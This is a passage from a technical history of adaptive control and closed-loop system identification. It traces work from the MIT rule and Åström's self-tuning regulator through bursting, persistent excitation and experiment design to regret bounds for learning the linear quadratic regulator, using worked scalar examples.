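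The instability comes from the speed of adaptation relative to the speed of the plant. When γr² is small, θ approaches its correct value at a rate of about γr² per second, while the plant's transients die out at a rate of 0.5 per second. The rule adjusts the gain as if the present error resulted from the present gain, but the error reflects the gain of a second or two earlier. This delay hardly matters if adaptation is slow, but when adaptation is about as fast as the plant, the rule keeps adjusting the gain for errors that it has already corrected.

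Slow adaptation does not always prevent instability. A common simplification multiplies the error by the command r instead of by y_m. In a 1987 paper, Åström averaged over the fast signals and showed that this version is unstable when the command is a single sine wave that the plant delays by more than 90 degrees. The error then has, on average, the wrong sign. For the plant above, this happens at any frequency over 1 radian per second, however small γ is.

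### The self-tuning regulator

A different design, the self-tuning regulator, came from process control. In the 1960s Åström modelled a paper machine from records of normal production and calculated the controller that would minimise the variance of its output. Just compiling the program that fitted the model took 20 minutes. The self-tuning regulator, which Åström and Björn Wittenmark published in 1973, refits the model and recalculates the controller at every step. According to Åström's lecture, this takes about 35 lines of code.

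Its simplest form suits the scalar plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t). The designer assumes a value of 1 for the response b, fits the remaining parameter by least squares, and uses the result as the gain:

k̂ = Σx(t)[x(t+1) − u(t)] / Σx(t)²

u(t) = −k̂ x(t)

For a long record under gain k, this estimate is a + (1 − b)k. The room (a = 0.9, b = 0.5) and the reactor (a = 2.1, b = 2.0) were indistinguishable under a gain of 0.8, so the first new gain is 1.3 for both. Their records differ under the new gain. In the room, fitting each new record gives 1.55, then about 1.68, and finally the ideal 1.8. In the reactor, the gain alternates between 1.3 and 0.8 without reaching the ideal 1.05. Åström gives the condition that the assumed response must have the right sign and be more than half the true response, and in the reactor it is exactly half. Assuming 1.5 instead of 1 leads to the ideal gain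 in both plants.

The method also tolerates some errors in the model. Åström considers disturbances that carry over from one step to the next, which adds a third unknown, but the regulator still fits only one parameter. If that parameter converges, successive outputs become uncorrelated, as they are under the best possible controller, so the regulator can reach the right gain even though its model is wrong.

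Self-tuning regulators went into service on paper machines, tankers and an ore crusher in Kiruna. The crusher's regulator ran from Lund, 1,400 kilometres away, over a telephone line and a home-made modem. It received a new measurement every 20 seconds.

Around 1980 several researchers proved that adaptive controllers of this kind are stable. According to Åström, the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's time delay and the sign of its response, that the model was at least as complex as the plant, and that the plant's inverse was stable. He considered the assumption about complexity very restrictive, since nearly all control design uses simplified models. He also pointed out the paradox that a designer who knew the delay and the sign could often build a fixed high-gain controller that handled the uncertainty without adapting.

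### Bursting

Adaptive controllers sometimes ran quietly for a long time, broke into violent oscillation and then recovered without help. In 1985 the control theorist Brian Anderson traced this behaviour, called bursting, to a lack of information in the signals, in *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena*. A plant with two unknowns is enough to show how it happens:

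y′ + cy = bu

The controller is to make deviations die out at a rate of 5 per unit of time, or in engineering terms to place the closed-loop pole at −5. A negative pole means decay, and a positive pole means growth. With estimates b̂ and ĉ, the controller applies

u = −ky + hr, where k = (5 − ĉ)/b̂ and h = 5/b̂

The second term brings the output to the set-point r. Once the plant has settled there, y′ is zero and the measurements satisfy cy = bu, so they determine only the ratio b/c. If the true values are b = c = 1, every pair of equal estimates fits the data perfectly.

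Small disturbances and measurement errors keep moving the estimates. The estimator corrects errors that change the ratio, because they affect its predictions, but it doesn't correct movement along the line b̂ = ĉ. Estimators that track changing plants make this worse because they gradually discount old data. If each step reduces the weight of earlier data by 1 per cent, the variance that the estimator assigns to an unobserved direction grows more than 20,000-fold in 1,000 steps. A slight error can then move the estimates a long way.

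Substituting equal estimates β into the controller puts the true pole at −5/β:

| Both estimates | Feedback gain k | True pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 49 | −50 |
| −0.2 | −26 | +25 |

The output could rest exactly at the set-point at every point on the line, so an operator watching it sees nothing unusual. Because the estimates change in discrete steps, they can jump across zero, where the gain would be infinite. At −0.2 the feedback has the wrong sign, and any deviation doubles about every 0.03 units of time. In a real plant, the high gains on the way to zero may cause instability earlier because of dynamics that the model omits.

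The instability makes the input and output vary strongly and no longer in a fixed ratio, so the estimator can determine b and c separately. The estimates return to about 1, the gain to 4 and the pole to −5. The plant settles, the signals stop varying and the drift starts again. Here the estimator runs out of information because the controller is working well, unlike in the turn-off problem, where a cautious controller acts too weakly to learn.

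### Persistent excitation

Preventing the drift requires signals that keep revealing errors in every combination of the parameters. If b̂ is wrong by p and ĉ by q, the prediction of y′ is wrong by pu − qy. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t and all p and q with p² + q² = 1,

∫ [p u(τ) − q y(τ)]² dτ ≥ α, integrating from t to t + T

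At the constant set-point, u and y are equal, so the integral is zero for p = q, the direction of the drift. A single step in the set-point does not satisfy the condition either, because it provides new information only while the plant responds, and later windows contain none.

A sine-wave input reveals two numbers about the plant, the factor by which it changes the wave's amplitude and the delay it adds. A constant input reveals only one. Identifying 2n unknown parameters of a linear plant therefore takes an input with n different non-zero frequencies. One frequency is enough for b and c, and a plant with ten unknowns needs five.

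Slow changes of set-point can contain enough frequencies to satisfy the condition and still give poor estimates. For the plant with b = c = 1, a very slow sine wave leaves y almost equal to u. The first section used the quantity D to measure how independently the input and output vary. Over equally long records, D is about 2,500 times larger for a sine wave at 1 radian per unit of time than for one of the same amplitude at 0.01.

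### The dispute over unmodelled dynamics

By then designers had replaced the MIT rule with laws that came with stability proofs. For a first-order plant and the controller u = θ₁r − θ₂y, the new law was

dθ₁/dt = −γre and dθ₂/dt = γye

The proof combines the squared tracking error and the squared parameter errors into one quantity and shows that it never grows. The tracking error then goes to zero for any adaptation rate, so the MIT rule's limit on adaptation rate no longer applies. The parameters need not reach their correct values. The proof assumes that the plant is first-order.

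Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, challenged the assumption that the designer's model includes all of the plant's dynamics. In their example, the designer believes that the plant is y′ + y = 2u and wants it to behave like y_m′ + 3y_m = 3r, so the ideal gains are θ₁ = 1.5 on the reference and θ₂ = 1 on the feedback. The real plant also has a component about 15 times faster than the modeled part. The loop would be stable for any positive θ₂ without this fast component, but with it the loop becomes unstable when θ₂ exceeds about 17.

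Rohrs and colleagues described two ways adaptation drives the gain past such a limit. The first occurs when the command contains a sine wave at about 16.1 radians per second, where the real plant delays its input by 180 degrees. The second requires only an oscillating disturbance in the measured output, even with a constant command. The disturbance adds a ripple to both y and e, and the law for θ₂ accumulates the average of their product ye, which is positive however small the ripple is. As long as the ripple is small and adaptation is slow, θ₂ climbs at about γ/2 times the mean square of the ripple, and θ₁ rises with it, so the average output stays close to the set-point. At γ = 1, a ripple of constant amplitude 0.5 would take θ₂ from 1 to 17 in a little over four minutes. They concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence on plants with unmodelled dynamics.

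Rohrs had presented such examples at a conference in 1982, and Åström answered in *Interactions between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984). He argued that the outcome depends on the signals that drive the adaptation. If the command is a single sine wave, slow adaptation can come to rest only where the real loop matches the reference model at that frequency. For the Rohrs plant this gives:

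| Command frequency (radians per second) | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 7.31 |
| 16.1 | 0.00 | 17.0 |

Commands at 1 or 2 radians per second lead to gains near the ideal values of 1.5 and 1, despite the unmodelled component. At 16.1 radians per second, the frequency in Rohrs's command, the only gains that make the plant's output match the reference model's put the system at the limit of stability. The algorithm fits a first-order model at the frequency of the command, and such a model is useless at Rohrs's frequency.

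In *Stability of Adaptive Systems*, Anderson, Bitmead and colleagues (1986) showed more generally that parameter errors shrink exponentially under persistent excitation, and that a system with this property tolerates small disturbances and small amounts of unmodelled dynamics. Their analysis assumes that the parameters adapt slowly enough for averages to describe them well.

Neither reply restores the original claim that the algorithms work for any signal and any adaptation rate. The sine wave at 16.1 looks contrived, and a designer can filter out commands at such frequencies. The drift under a constant command is a more serious objection, because factories normally run with a fixed set-point and a slight ripple. Åström and Anderson could explain the drift, but their remedy depends on excitation that routine operation often does not provide.

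### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop adapting when the signals carry too little information. A controller with a dead zone keeps its parameters fixed while the error is no larger than the known disturbances could produce, which prevents the drift in the Rohrs example. The designer has to know how large the disturbances can be, and the controller will not adapt to small real changes in the plant. A controller can also monitor excitation directly and freeze any combination of parameters that the recent data do not determine.

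Limits on the estimates protect against bursting in a similar way. If the designer of the plant with b = c = 1 knows that both values lie between 0.5 and 2, keeping the estimates in that range prevents a change of sign. Drift along the line b̂ = ĉ can then move the true pole only between −10 and −2.5.

Learning fewer parameters can remove the ambiguity. If the designer fixes ĉ at 1, measurements at a constant set-point determine b̂. The fixed value need not be exact. If b and c are both really 2, the controller estimates b̂ as 1 and uses a gain of 4, which puts the true pole at −10, faster than intended but stable. Such a simplified model may be valid only for some controllers, so a large change of gain can still cause trouble.

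A controller that needs several parameters has to probe the system to estimate them. Åström recommends adding perturbation signals when normal operation does not provide enough excitation. The perturbations should be at frequencies where the model is accurate.

An operator can avoid the cost of permanent probing by running the adaptation only until performance is satisfactory, then switching it off. Åström describes an auto-tuner, developed with Tore Hägglund, that makes the experiment very short. It temporarily replaces the controller with a relay, which switches the input between d above and d below its normal level according to the sign of the error. Many plants then settle into a steady oscillation. If the output swings by A on either side of its mean, the gain at which ordinary proportional feedback would begin to oscillate is about

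4d/(πA)

With d = 1 and A = 0.2, this critical gain is about 6.4. The tuner has to measure only this gain and the period of the oscillation, which standard rules convert into controller settings. Like the MH-96, the relay uses oscillation to measure how much gain the plant can take, but the relay experiment ends after a few cycles, and the operator can limit the output swing by reducing d. If the plant's behavior varies with operating conditions, the controller can store the settings for each condition in a table and reuse them. According to Åström's lecture, more than 100,000 controllers have relay auto-tuning.

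## From the 1990s: identifying a plant in closed loop at limited cost

Relay auto-tuning suits simple controllers. A better controller usually needs a fuller model, and from around 1990 engineers increasingly built such models from batches of data. They left the existing controller unchanged while they recorded data, fitted a model and designed a new controller from it, then repeated the procedure if the result was not good enough. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) describes this as adaptive control with identification and redesign on separate time scales, which makes it easier to analyse. Process engineers adopted the approach quickly because they had always disliked opening the loop for an experiment, and their computers were already collecting thousands of closed-loop measurements.

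### How feedback biases a model

Feedback makes the input respond to disturbances, as with the cold draught in the first section, so the recorded relationship between input and output comes partly from the controller.

A basic estimator compares input and output one frequency at a time. At each frequency the plant multiplies a sine wave by a complex number G, which gives the change in amplitude and the delay. Suppose the controller applies u = −Cy + e, where e is the probing. Over a long record the estimate tends to

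Ĝ = [P_e G + P_c (−1/C)] / (P_e + P_c)

P_e is the power of the probing at that frequency. P_c is |C|² times the power of the disturbance, where the disturbance is measured as the output movement it would cause without feedback. The estimate is a weighted average of the plant and −1/C, the negative inverse of the controller. If G = 1, C = 0.8 and the two powers are equal, the estimate is −0.125, which has the wrong sign. Without probing it is −1.25, and collecting more data does not correct the error.

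*Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data* (Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues, 2007) describes a continuous metal caster where this happened. A valve controlled the height of the molten metal in the mould. The company fitted models to data from normal operation, but the models were strongly biased towards −1/C, so controllers designed from them performed very poorly. Adding a sum of sine waves to the controller's output and fitting a model only at those frequencies gave a result very similar to the caster's theoretical model.

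### Direct, indirect and joint methods

The direct method fits a plant model to the recorded inputs and outputs as if there were no feedback. To avoid bias from the feedback, it also fits a noise model, which describes how the disturbance carries over from one step to the next. With enough informative data, the plant model's remaining error at each frequency equals the noise model's error times the correlation between input and disturbance, divided by the power of the input. A poor noise model therefore biases the plant model in closed loop, but not in open loop, where that correlation is zero.

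The indirect method uses the probing signal, which is independent of the disturbance, to estimate how the whole closed loop responds, and then calculates the plant from that estimate and the known controller. For the scalar plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t) under gain k, the closed-loop estimate gives b and a − bk, and adding bk gives a. As Pelckmans points out, this requires knowing both the probing signal and the controller. For the reactor (a = 2.1, b = 2.0), if the controller applied a gain of 0.7 but its documentation gave 0.8, the estimate of a would be 2.3.

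The joint input-output method treats both the input and the output as responses to the probing. It estimates the two responses, then divides the output's by the input's to estimate the plant G. Both responses contain the factor 1/(1 + GC), which cancels, so the engineer does not need to know the controller C. The feedback still has to be linear.

Goodwin and colleagues compared methods on a simulated plant whose actuator could not exceed a fixed range. They deliberately used too simple a noise model, and averaged the estimates from 400 runs of 3,000 measurements:

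| | a | b | Steady-state response b/(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True plant | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| Direct | 0.863 | 0.304 | 2.23 |
| Indirect | 0.775 | 0.152 | 0.67 |
| Virtual closed loop | 0.796 | 0.199 | 0.97 |

The direct method did poorly because the noise model was poor, and the indirect method did poorly because the actuator limit made the real controller differ from the assumed one. As a compromise, the paper proposes the virtual closed loop, which subtracts from the recorded input the feedback that a controller without the limit would have applied. It treats the remainder, including the effect of the actuator limit, as a known outside signal. The remainder is still somewhat correlated with the disturbance, so a bad noise model can still cause a small bias.

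The more recent *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* shows further limits to the direct method, whose errors do not vanish with more data when sensors add noise or when correlated disturbances enter the loop at different points. The paper explores a "joint-direct" method that predicts several signals at once and can handle both problems.

### When closed-loop data are better

Until the 1990s much of industry believed that a valid experiment required opening the loop. For control design, the opposite is often true, and the scalar plant shows why. Suppose the engineer records N steps under gain k, with random probing of variance s², and wants to predict the closed-loop coefficient a − bk′ under a new gain k′. With independent disturbances of variance σ² and an output variance V, the variance of the prediction is about

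(σ²/N) × [1/V + (k′ − k)²/s²]

Only the second term depends on the distance between the gains. It is zero if the plant already runs at the gain the engineer will finally choose. The errors in a and b may be large, but they cancel in the combination that matters.

For the room (a = 0.9, b = 0.5), the ideal gain is a/b = 1.8. Three experiments of 1,000 steps, with σ = 1, give the following accuracy:

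| Experiment | Input variance | Output variance | Standard error of the ideal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller off, s = 0.1 | 0.01 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Controller off, s = 1.8 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 0.066 |
| Gain 1.8, s = 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.063 |

The closed-loop experiment is far more accurate than the open-loop one with the same probing, mostly because the feedback also moves the input. If the two experiments instead have the same input variance, they are about equally accurate, but the open-loop experiment disturbs the room nearly ten times as much.

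*For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* (Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne, 1996) proved a general version. The proof assumes that the model class contains the real plant, so that all errors come from noise, and that the engineer estimates both a plant model and a noise model. The controller must also depend smoothly on both models at each frequency, a condition that common designs based on quadratic costs or worst-case amplification do not generally meet. Under these assumptions, the best experiment runs in closed loop. For two standard designs, which minimise the output variance or imitate a reference model, the best controller to run during the experiment is the ideal one.

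Nobody knows the ideal controller beforehand, so Hjalmarsson and colleagues also analysed a practical scheme. The engineer runs the first part of the experiment in open loop, designs a provisional controller, and collects the remaining data with it running. For their two standard designs, they proved that this scheme outperforms a purely open-loop experiment with the same number of measurements, if that number is large enough.

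They simulated a second-order plant with 1,000 measurements. Open-loop data caused 14 times as much loss of control performance as data collected under the ideal controller, and 74 times as much when the probing was weaker. But the input variance was also about 9 times larger in closed loop, and about 54 times larger in the case with weaker probing, so part of the advantage came from stronger excitation. At equal input variance, the closed loop still improved performance by more than 50 per cent, and the output varied considerably less. The practical scheme did almost as well as the ideal one for most ways of dividing the time between the open-loop and closed-loop phases. But if the open-loop phase was too short, the provisional controller sometimes made the plant unstable, and the reported averages exclude those runs.

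The owner of a plant in production usually wants to protect its output. Gevers compares open-loop and closed-loop experiments with equal output variance on a plant that remains stable up to a feedback gain of 2.2. Over 100 runs, the largest gain that stabilised every model in a 95 per cent confidence set averaged 1.36 with open-loop data and 2.04 with closed-loop data. Goodwin and colleagues likewise conclude that a closed-loop experiment is best when the output's variation is limited. Feedback suppresses the disturbance, which leaves more of the permitted variation for the test signal.

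### Models that suit only some controllers

The benefit of recording data under the final controller reflects a broader problem. A model can be good enough for one controller and dangerous for another. Take the plants

A: y′ + y = u

B: 0.1y″ + 1.1y′ + y = u

Plant B is plant A with an additional component that responds ten times faster than A. Suppose the controller applies the input u = K(r − y), where r is the set-point and y is the output. At K = 1, both plants respond to a change of set-point smoothly and in nearly the same way. At K = 100, A is still smooth, but B overshoots its final value by about 58 per cent and oscillates. If the real plant were B, an engineer who fitted A to records taken at K = 1 would have little warning that it would oscillate at K = 100.

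A model can also match a plant poorly in open loop and still be adequate for designing its controller. Gevers compares A with the model y′ = u. Under a constant input, A's output settles while the model's grows without limit. Under a feedback gain of 100, the two behave almost identically, with deviations dying out at a rate of 101 in A and 100 in the model.

A model should therefore be most accurate at the frequencies that matter to the next controller, but the engineer can't design that controller without a model, so identification and redesign are repeated. The repetition does not generally converge to the best controller the model class allows, and it can make the loop unstable. According to Gevers, the largest improvement in most practical results comes after the first closed-loop identification.

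Changing the controller in small steps, with a check before each one, reduces the risk. Suppose a linear plant is stable under gain K. The engineer adds sine waves to the input and measures how strongly they appear in the output. If M is the largest amplification at any frequency, the loop will remain stable under any new gain K′ with

|K′ − K| × M < 1

The check needs no plant model. For plant B, M is 0.5 at gain 1, so the gain may rise by up to 2. At gain 10 it may rise by almost 10, but at gain 100 only by about 34. Plant A would allow an increase of 101 at gain 100, so the measurement reveals the fast component that the simpler model leaves out. The condition is cautious, since B is stable at every positive gain. It also assumes an exact measurement of M, so the engineer would have to leave a margin for error.

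The "windsurfer" approach, which Anderson and Kosut proposed in 1991, applies the same caution to bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the controller acts. It is named after the way people learn to windsurf, starting with slow corrections and adding faster ones with practice. As Goodwin and colleagues describe it, the engineer fits a model over a limited bandwidth, uses it to design a controller with a slightly wider one, collects new data under that controller, and repeats the process. Feedback can reliably suppress disturbances only at frequencies where the model's relative error is less than one, so the accuracy of the current model limits how much each step can widen the bandwidth.

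### The least costly experiment

Small steps are also cheaper. In the formula for a − bk′, the probing power needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the change in gain. Traditional experiment design fixed the probing power and maximised accuracy. Bombois, Scorletti and Van den Hof (2005), in *Least Disturbing Closed-Loop Identification Experiment for Control*, turned the problem around. They fix the accuracy that the next controller requires and minimise

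J = α_y P_y + α_u P_u

where P_y and P_u are the power that probing adds to the output and the input, and the engineer chooses the weights α_y and α_u.

The information matrix connects accuracy with cost. For the scalar plant with white-noise probing its expected value is

(N/σ²) × [ V, −kV ; −kV, k²V + s² ]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Its inverse is the covariance matrix of the estimates of a and b. Without probing the matrix has no inverse, which is the ambiguity between the room and the reactor again. V equals (σ² + b²s²)/(1 − (a − bk)²), so every entry is a constant plus a multiple of s². The cost J is also a multiple of s². The engineer can thus look for the smallest s² that makes the matrix large enough.

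Suppose the new coefficient should have a standard error of 0.05 after 10,000 steps with σ = 1. Moving from a gain of 0.8 to the ideal gain then requires s = 0.20 for the room, where the ideal is 1.8, and s = 0.05 for the reactor, where it is 1.05. This probing raises the output variance by about 1 per cent in both plants.

Probing at the right frequency can reduce the cost further. In the room at gain 0.8, slow and fast probing of the same small power give nearly the same information about b. Slow probing adds s² to the output power but only 0.04s² to the input power, because the controller counteracts most of the probing signal. Probing that changes sign at every step adds 0.11s² to the output power and 1.6s² to the input power. Fast probing therefore has the lower cost if α_y is more than about 1.8 times α_u. Below that ratio, slow probing has the lower cost, provided that the disturbance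 does not drift slowly.

Bombois and colleagues compute the whole spectrum of the probing, which is how its power is distributed over frequencies. They describe it with a finite list of numbers, and both J and the information matrix depend linearly on these numbers, apart from a constant in the matrix. The experiment will produce a fitted model and a set of plants that contains the real one with a chosen probability. The accuracy requirement comes from the intended controller, which must keep a weighted measure of worst-case amplification below 1 for every plant in that set. At each frequency this condition becomes a linear matrix inequality, a type of constraint that standard optimisation programs handle reliably. In practice the engineer checks it on a grid of frequencies.

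Longer experiments need weaker probing, and if the controller is complex enough, a long enough experiment needs no probing at all. For the model types they examined, Bombois and colleagues also found that a closed-loop experiment needs less probing power at the input than an open-loop experiment of the same length, because the controller turns disturbances into informative inputs.

The method's weakness is that it requires the plant's parameters, the noise variance and the model that the experiment will produce before the experiment begins. Engineers have to use earlier estimates or design for several candidate plants at once. Poor prior knowledge can make the test signal much less informative. For a first-order plant with one uncertain parameter, Goodwin and colleagues compared test signals by their worst-case relative variance. A single sine wave, optimal for the nominal plant, gave 7.75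 times the variance of the best robust signal, and band-limited white noise gave about 12 times. A signal with power inversely proportional to frequency came within a factor of 1.43, and designing it required only the range of the parameter.

### Predictive control with added excitation

A predictive controller can choose probing and control together during operation. At every step, it uses its model to plan inputs over a fixed number of future steps, applies only the first, measures the result and plans again. Predictive control is widespread in industry, but when it works well it yields too little information about the plant, as the bursting adaptive controllers did.

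In *Forward-looking persistent excitation in model predictive control*, Brüggemann and Bitmead (2020) divide earlier remedies into added constraints and added rewards. Genceli and Nikolaou (1996) required the planned inputs to be periodic and persistently exciting. Marafioti and colleagues (2014) constrained only the first input, because it is the only one applied to the plant, and considered past inputs when judging whether it was informative enough. Larsson and colleagues (2015) used a constraint based on the information matrix.

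Other designs add the expected parameter uncertainty to the objective being minimized, so the controller probes when the expected information appears to justify the disturbance. This resembles the weighted one-step rule for dual control, with a longer horizon. However, the controller replaces its plan at every step, so it can schedule an informative input for the end of the horizon, apply one that provides little excitation now, and do the same at the next step. The planned excitation may therefore never reach the plant.

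Brüggemann and Bitmead avoid this by putting the excitation into the target. Before operation begins, the engineer chooses a small, repeating pattern of inputs around the desired operating point and calculates the matching cycle of states. An ordinary predictive controller then tracks this cycle, while recursive least squares updates the model and gradually discounts old data. If disturbances are small enough, the state converges exponentially to a neighbourhood of the intended cycle, and the parameter estimates converge exponentially to a neighbourhood of their true values. The proof applies only when the state and the estimates start close enough to the cycle and the true values. It also assumes that the controller can measure the full state and that states and inputs are unconstrained. The drawback is that the plant keeps moving around its operating point for as long as the pattern continues.

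### Probing within output limits

The least costly experiment limits only the average power of the probing. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, from 2025, instead limits how much the probing perturbs the output at each step, and adjusts the probing as the model improves. It assumes that the plant is linear, that the engineer has chosen the correct model order, and that a known linear controller already keeps the loop stable.

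Because the loop is linear, the output is the sum of what would have happened without probing and a perturbation δ. For the scalar plant with probing d,

δ(t+1) = (a − bk) δ(t) + b d(t)

At each step the algorithm updates its estimates and works out which values of d would keep the next δ within the limits. It then chooses the one that reduces parameter uncertainty most. The gain in information is a convex quadratic function of d, so the best choice is always the lowest or the highest permitted value. A short formula identifies which of the two is better, so the algorithm needs no numerical optimisation. The signal therefore switches between two levels that change over time. The paper proves that it is persistently exciting if the disturbance always leaves both levels a reasonable chance of selection.

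The controller can exceed the limits if its estimates are wrong. Suppose the perturbation is at its limit of 0.1 and the controller estimates that it is running the room at gain 0.8. It will allow any d between −0.3 and 0.1. If the plant is really the reactor, d = −0.3 produces a perturbation of −0.55, more than five times the limit.

In some plants, the effect of a probe can build up over several steps, so probing that is acceptable now can make the limit impossible to meet later. The paper gives a sufficient condition: this problem is avoided if the limit is at least a certain multiple of the largest probe. In one simulated plant the multiple was zero, so any limit was feasible. In another it was about 5.1, so with probes of up to 0.05 the limit had to be about 0.26 to satisfy this condition. If no probe value is permitted at some step, the algorithm applies no probing and waits for the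 perturbation to die away.

The evidence comes from simulations with a set-point of 1 and 100 runs per setting. On the first plant, a standard random two-level signal often perturbed the output by more than 25 per cent of the set-point. The recursive design modelled the plant's frequency response about as accurately with much smaller perturbations. Tighter limits slowed the learning and shifted the probing towards frequencies to which the output responds weakly. The perturbations exceeded the limits early in the runs, when the estimates were poor, and did so by more with a limit of 0.12 than with one of 0.20.

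On the second plant with an added delay, the data were informative enough without probing, but allowing a perturbation of 0.02 made the estimates converge much faster. The limits apply only to the effect of the probing, so a disturbance can still push the output past a fixed temperature or pressure even when the algorithm's model of the plant is exact.

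## From 2011: how much output learning must cost

The recursive design limits how far each probe moves the output, but it does not limit what the learning costs over a whole run. Since 2011 researchers have worked out that total for a standard problem, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). The plant is linear, the disturbances are random, and each step costs q x(t)² + r u(t)². For the scalar plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), an engineer who knows a and b can calculate the best controller, u = −k*x, from

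p = q + a²pr/(r + b²p) and k* = abp/(r + b²p)

The first equation is a Riccati equation. Its positive solution p, multiplied by the variance of the disturbance, is the lowest possible average cost per step. If q, r and the disturbance variance are all 1, the best gain for the room (a = 0.9, b = 0.5) is 0.62, which gives an average cost of 2.12 per step. For the reactor (a = 2.1, b = 2.0), the best gain is 0.93 and the average cost is 1.98 per step.

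*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2025) traces the version with unknown a and b back to the self-tuning regulator of 1973. In 1986 Chen and Guo showed that certainty equivalence with probing that gradually fades can bring the average cost down to its optimum in the long run. But this kind of result doesn't specify how long that takes. A regret of either T^0.9 or √T satisfies it, though over a million steps the first is about 250,000 and the second is 1,000.

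In 2011 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári proved the first rate for a finite run, a regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Their optimistic controller considers all the plants that fit the data so far, picks the one with the lowest achievable cost, and acts as if that plant were real. If the guess is right, the cost is low, and if it is wrong, the measurements soon rule it out. The method was hard to use because, according to *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020), its regret bound grows exponentially with the size of the plant and finding the optimistic plant takes too much computation.

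### Where the square root comes from

A much simpler controller achieves the same rate. It uses certainty equivalence and adds random probing of variance s² to its input for T steps. Up to constant factors, the probing itself adds s² to the loss at each step, or T s² in total. As in the first section, the squared error of the estimated plant is about 1/(T s²).

What does a wrong model cost? At the best gain the cost curve is flat, like the bottom of a bowl, so a gain that is off by a small amount δ adds only about δ² to each step. Over T steps the model error costs T × 1/(T s²), which is 1/s², and

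regret ≈ T s² + 1/s²

The sum is smallest at s² = 1/√T, where each term equals √T. For T = 10,000, this gives a probing variance of 0.01 and a regret of 200, or 0.02 per step. A run four times as long has twice the regret, so the regret per step halves.

The constants depend on the plant. For the costs above, the same calculation gives a regret over 10,000 steps of about 310 for the room, or 1.5 per cent of the best controller's cost, and only about 96 for the reactor. Probing adds more to the cost in the reactor, but errors in the reactor's model matter less. If b is wrong by 0.01, and a is wrong by the amount that hides this error in closed loop, the best gain changes by 0.008 in the room and by only 0.0005 in the reactor.

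This derivation understates the cost because it assumes the controller has its final accuracy from the start. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, instead let the probing variance fall as 1/√t, so the controller probes most at the start, when it has the most time left to use what it learns. Ignoring constants again, the probing adds 2√T to the total cost. By step t it has supplied 2√t of information, so model error adds 1/(2√t) at that step and √T over the run. The total is 3√T, or 300 for 10,000 steps, and the engineer does not have to know T in advance.

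The flat bottom of the bowl is essential to this result. In 2018 Sarah Dean and co-workers had analysed a robust controller, one that allows for a whole range of possible plants. They could prove only that its extra cost was proportional to the model error ε, not to ε². The regret then becomes T s² + √T/s, which is smallest when s² is of order T^(−1/3) and grows as T^(2/3):

| Steps T | Regret if errors cost ε² | Regret if errors cost ε |
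|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 880 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 19,000 |

Mania and colleagues proved the ε² law for certainty equivalence, including when the controller receives only noisy measurements of the state. They credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first noticing that combining certainty equivalence with fading noise gives √T regret.

The law holds only when the model is already fairly accurate. The engineer in the first section, who mistook the reactor for the room, had a model far too inaccurate for the law to apply. Mania and colleagues point out that the robust controller tolerates much larger errors, and they consider robustness important while uncertainty is moderate. A sensible plan is therefore to start with a robust controller and switch to certainty equivalence once the model is accurate enough.

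### Why random probing is enough

Adding noise to the input is a crude way to explore, and it works badly in many other learning problems. A program that only deviates at random may need exponentially many attempts to discover a long sequence of correct moves. Simchowitz and Foster found that more sophisticated exploration could not improve the rate in LQR.

One reason is that most of the exploration comes from the disturbances. They keep moving the state, so the controller learns the closed-loop coefficient a − bk without any probing. The squared error in its estimate of that coefficient falls as 1/t, so the control cost added by this error over the whole run grows only as the logarithm of T. Probing is needed only to separate a from b. In a plant with n states and m inputs, the disturbances are enough to identify n² unknown numbers, which leaves nm for probing. Independent noise on every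 input provides information about all nm, so the controller does not need to choose which directions to explore.

Simchowitz and Foster proved that the best possible regret grows as √(m²nT), where m is the number of inputs, n the number of states and T the number of time steps. They also proved that certainty equivalence with random probing achieves this rate for any plant that some linear controller can stabilise. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the regret, while doubling the number of states raises it by about 41 per cent. The earlier bound of Mania and colleagues grew as √((n + m)³T), which is more than six times as large for ten states and two inputs, ignoring other constant factors.

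These theorems establish rates but are of little use for budgeting. One of Simchowitz and Foster's bounds limits the extra cost per step to 142 p⁸ times the squared model error. For the room, 142 p⁸ is about 59,000, while the actual factor is about 1.1 for small errors in the direction that probing has to resolve.

### Why no method can do better

Some researchers had hoped that regret would grow only logarithmically, as it does in many learning problems where the loss has a curved minimum. Simchowitz and Foster ruled this out by considering plants that look identical under good control.

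The room's best gain is 0.62. At that gain, a second plant with a = 0.962 and b = 0.6 has the same closed-loop coefficient as the room, 0.59, so their records are indistinguishable. But the second plant's best gain is 0.69. A learner can tell the two apart only by departing from u = −0.62x, and each departure adds to the cost if the plant is the room.

Let D be the sum of the squared departures over 10,000 steps. The departures add about D to the regret and determine b with a standard error of about 1/√D. If D is well below 100, the standard error is well above 0.1, which is the difference in b between the two plants. The learner will then often use the wrong gain for one of them, which adds about 0.1² to the regret at each step, or 100 over the run. If D is 100 or more, the departures add at least 100. Either way, the regret is of order √T on at least one of the plants.

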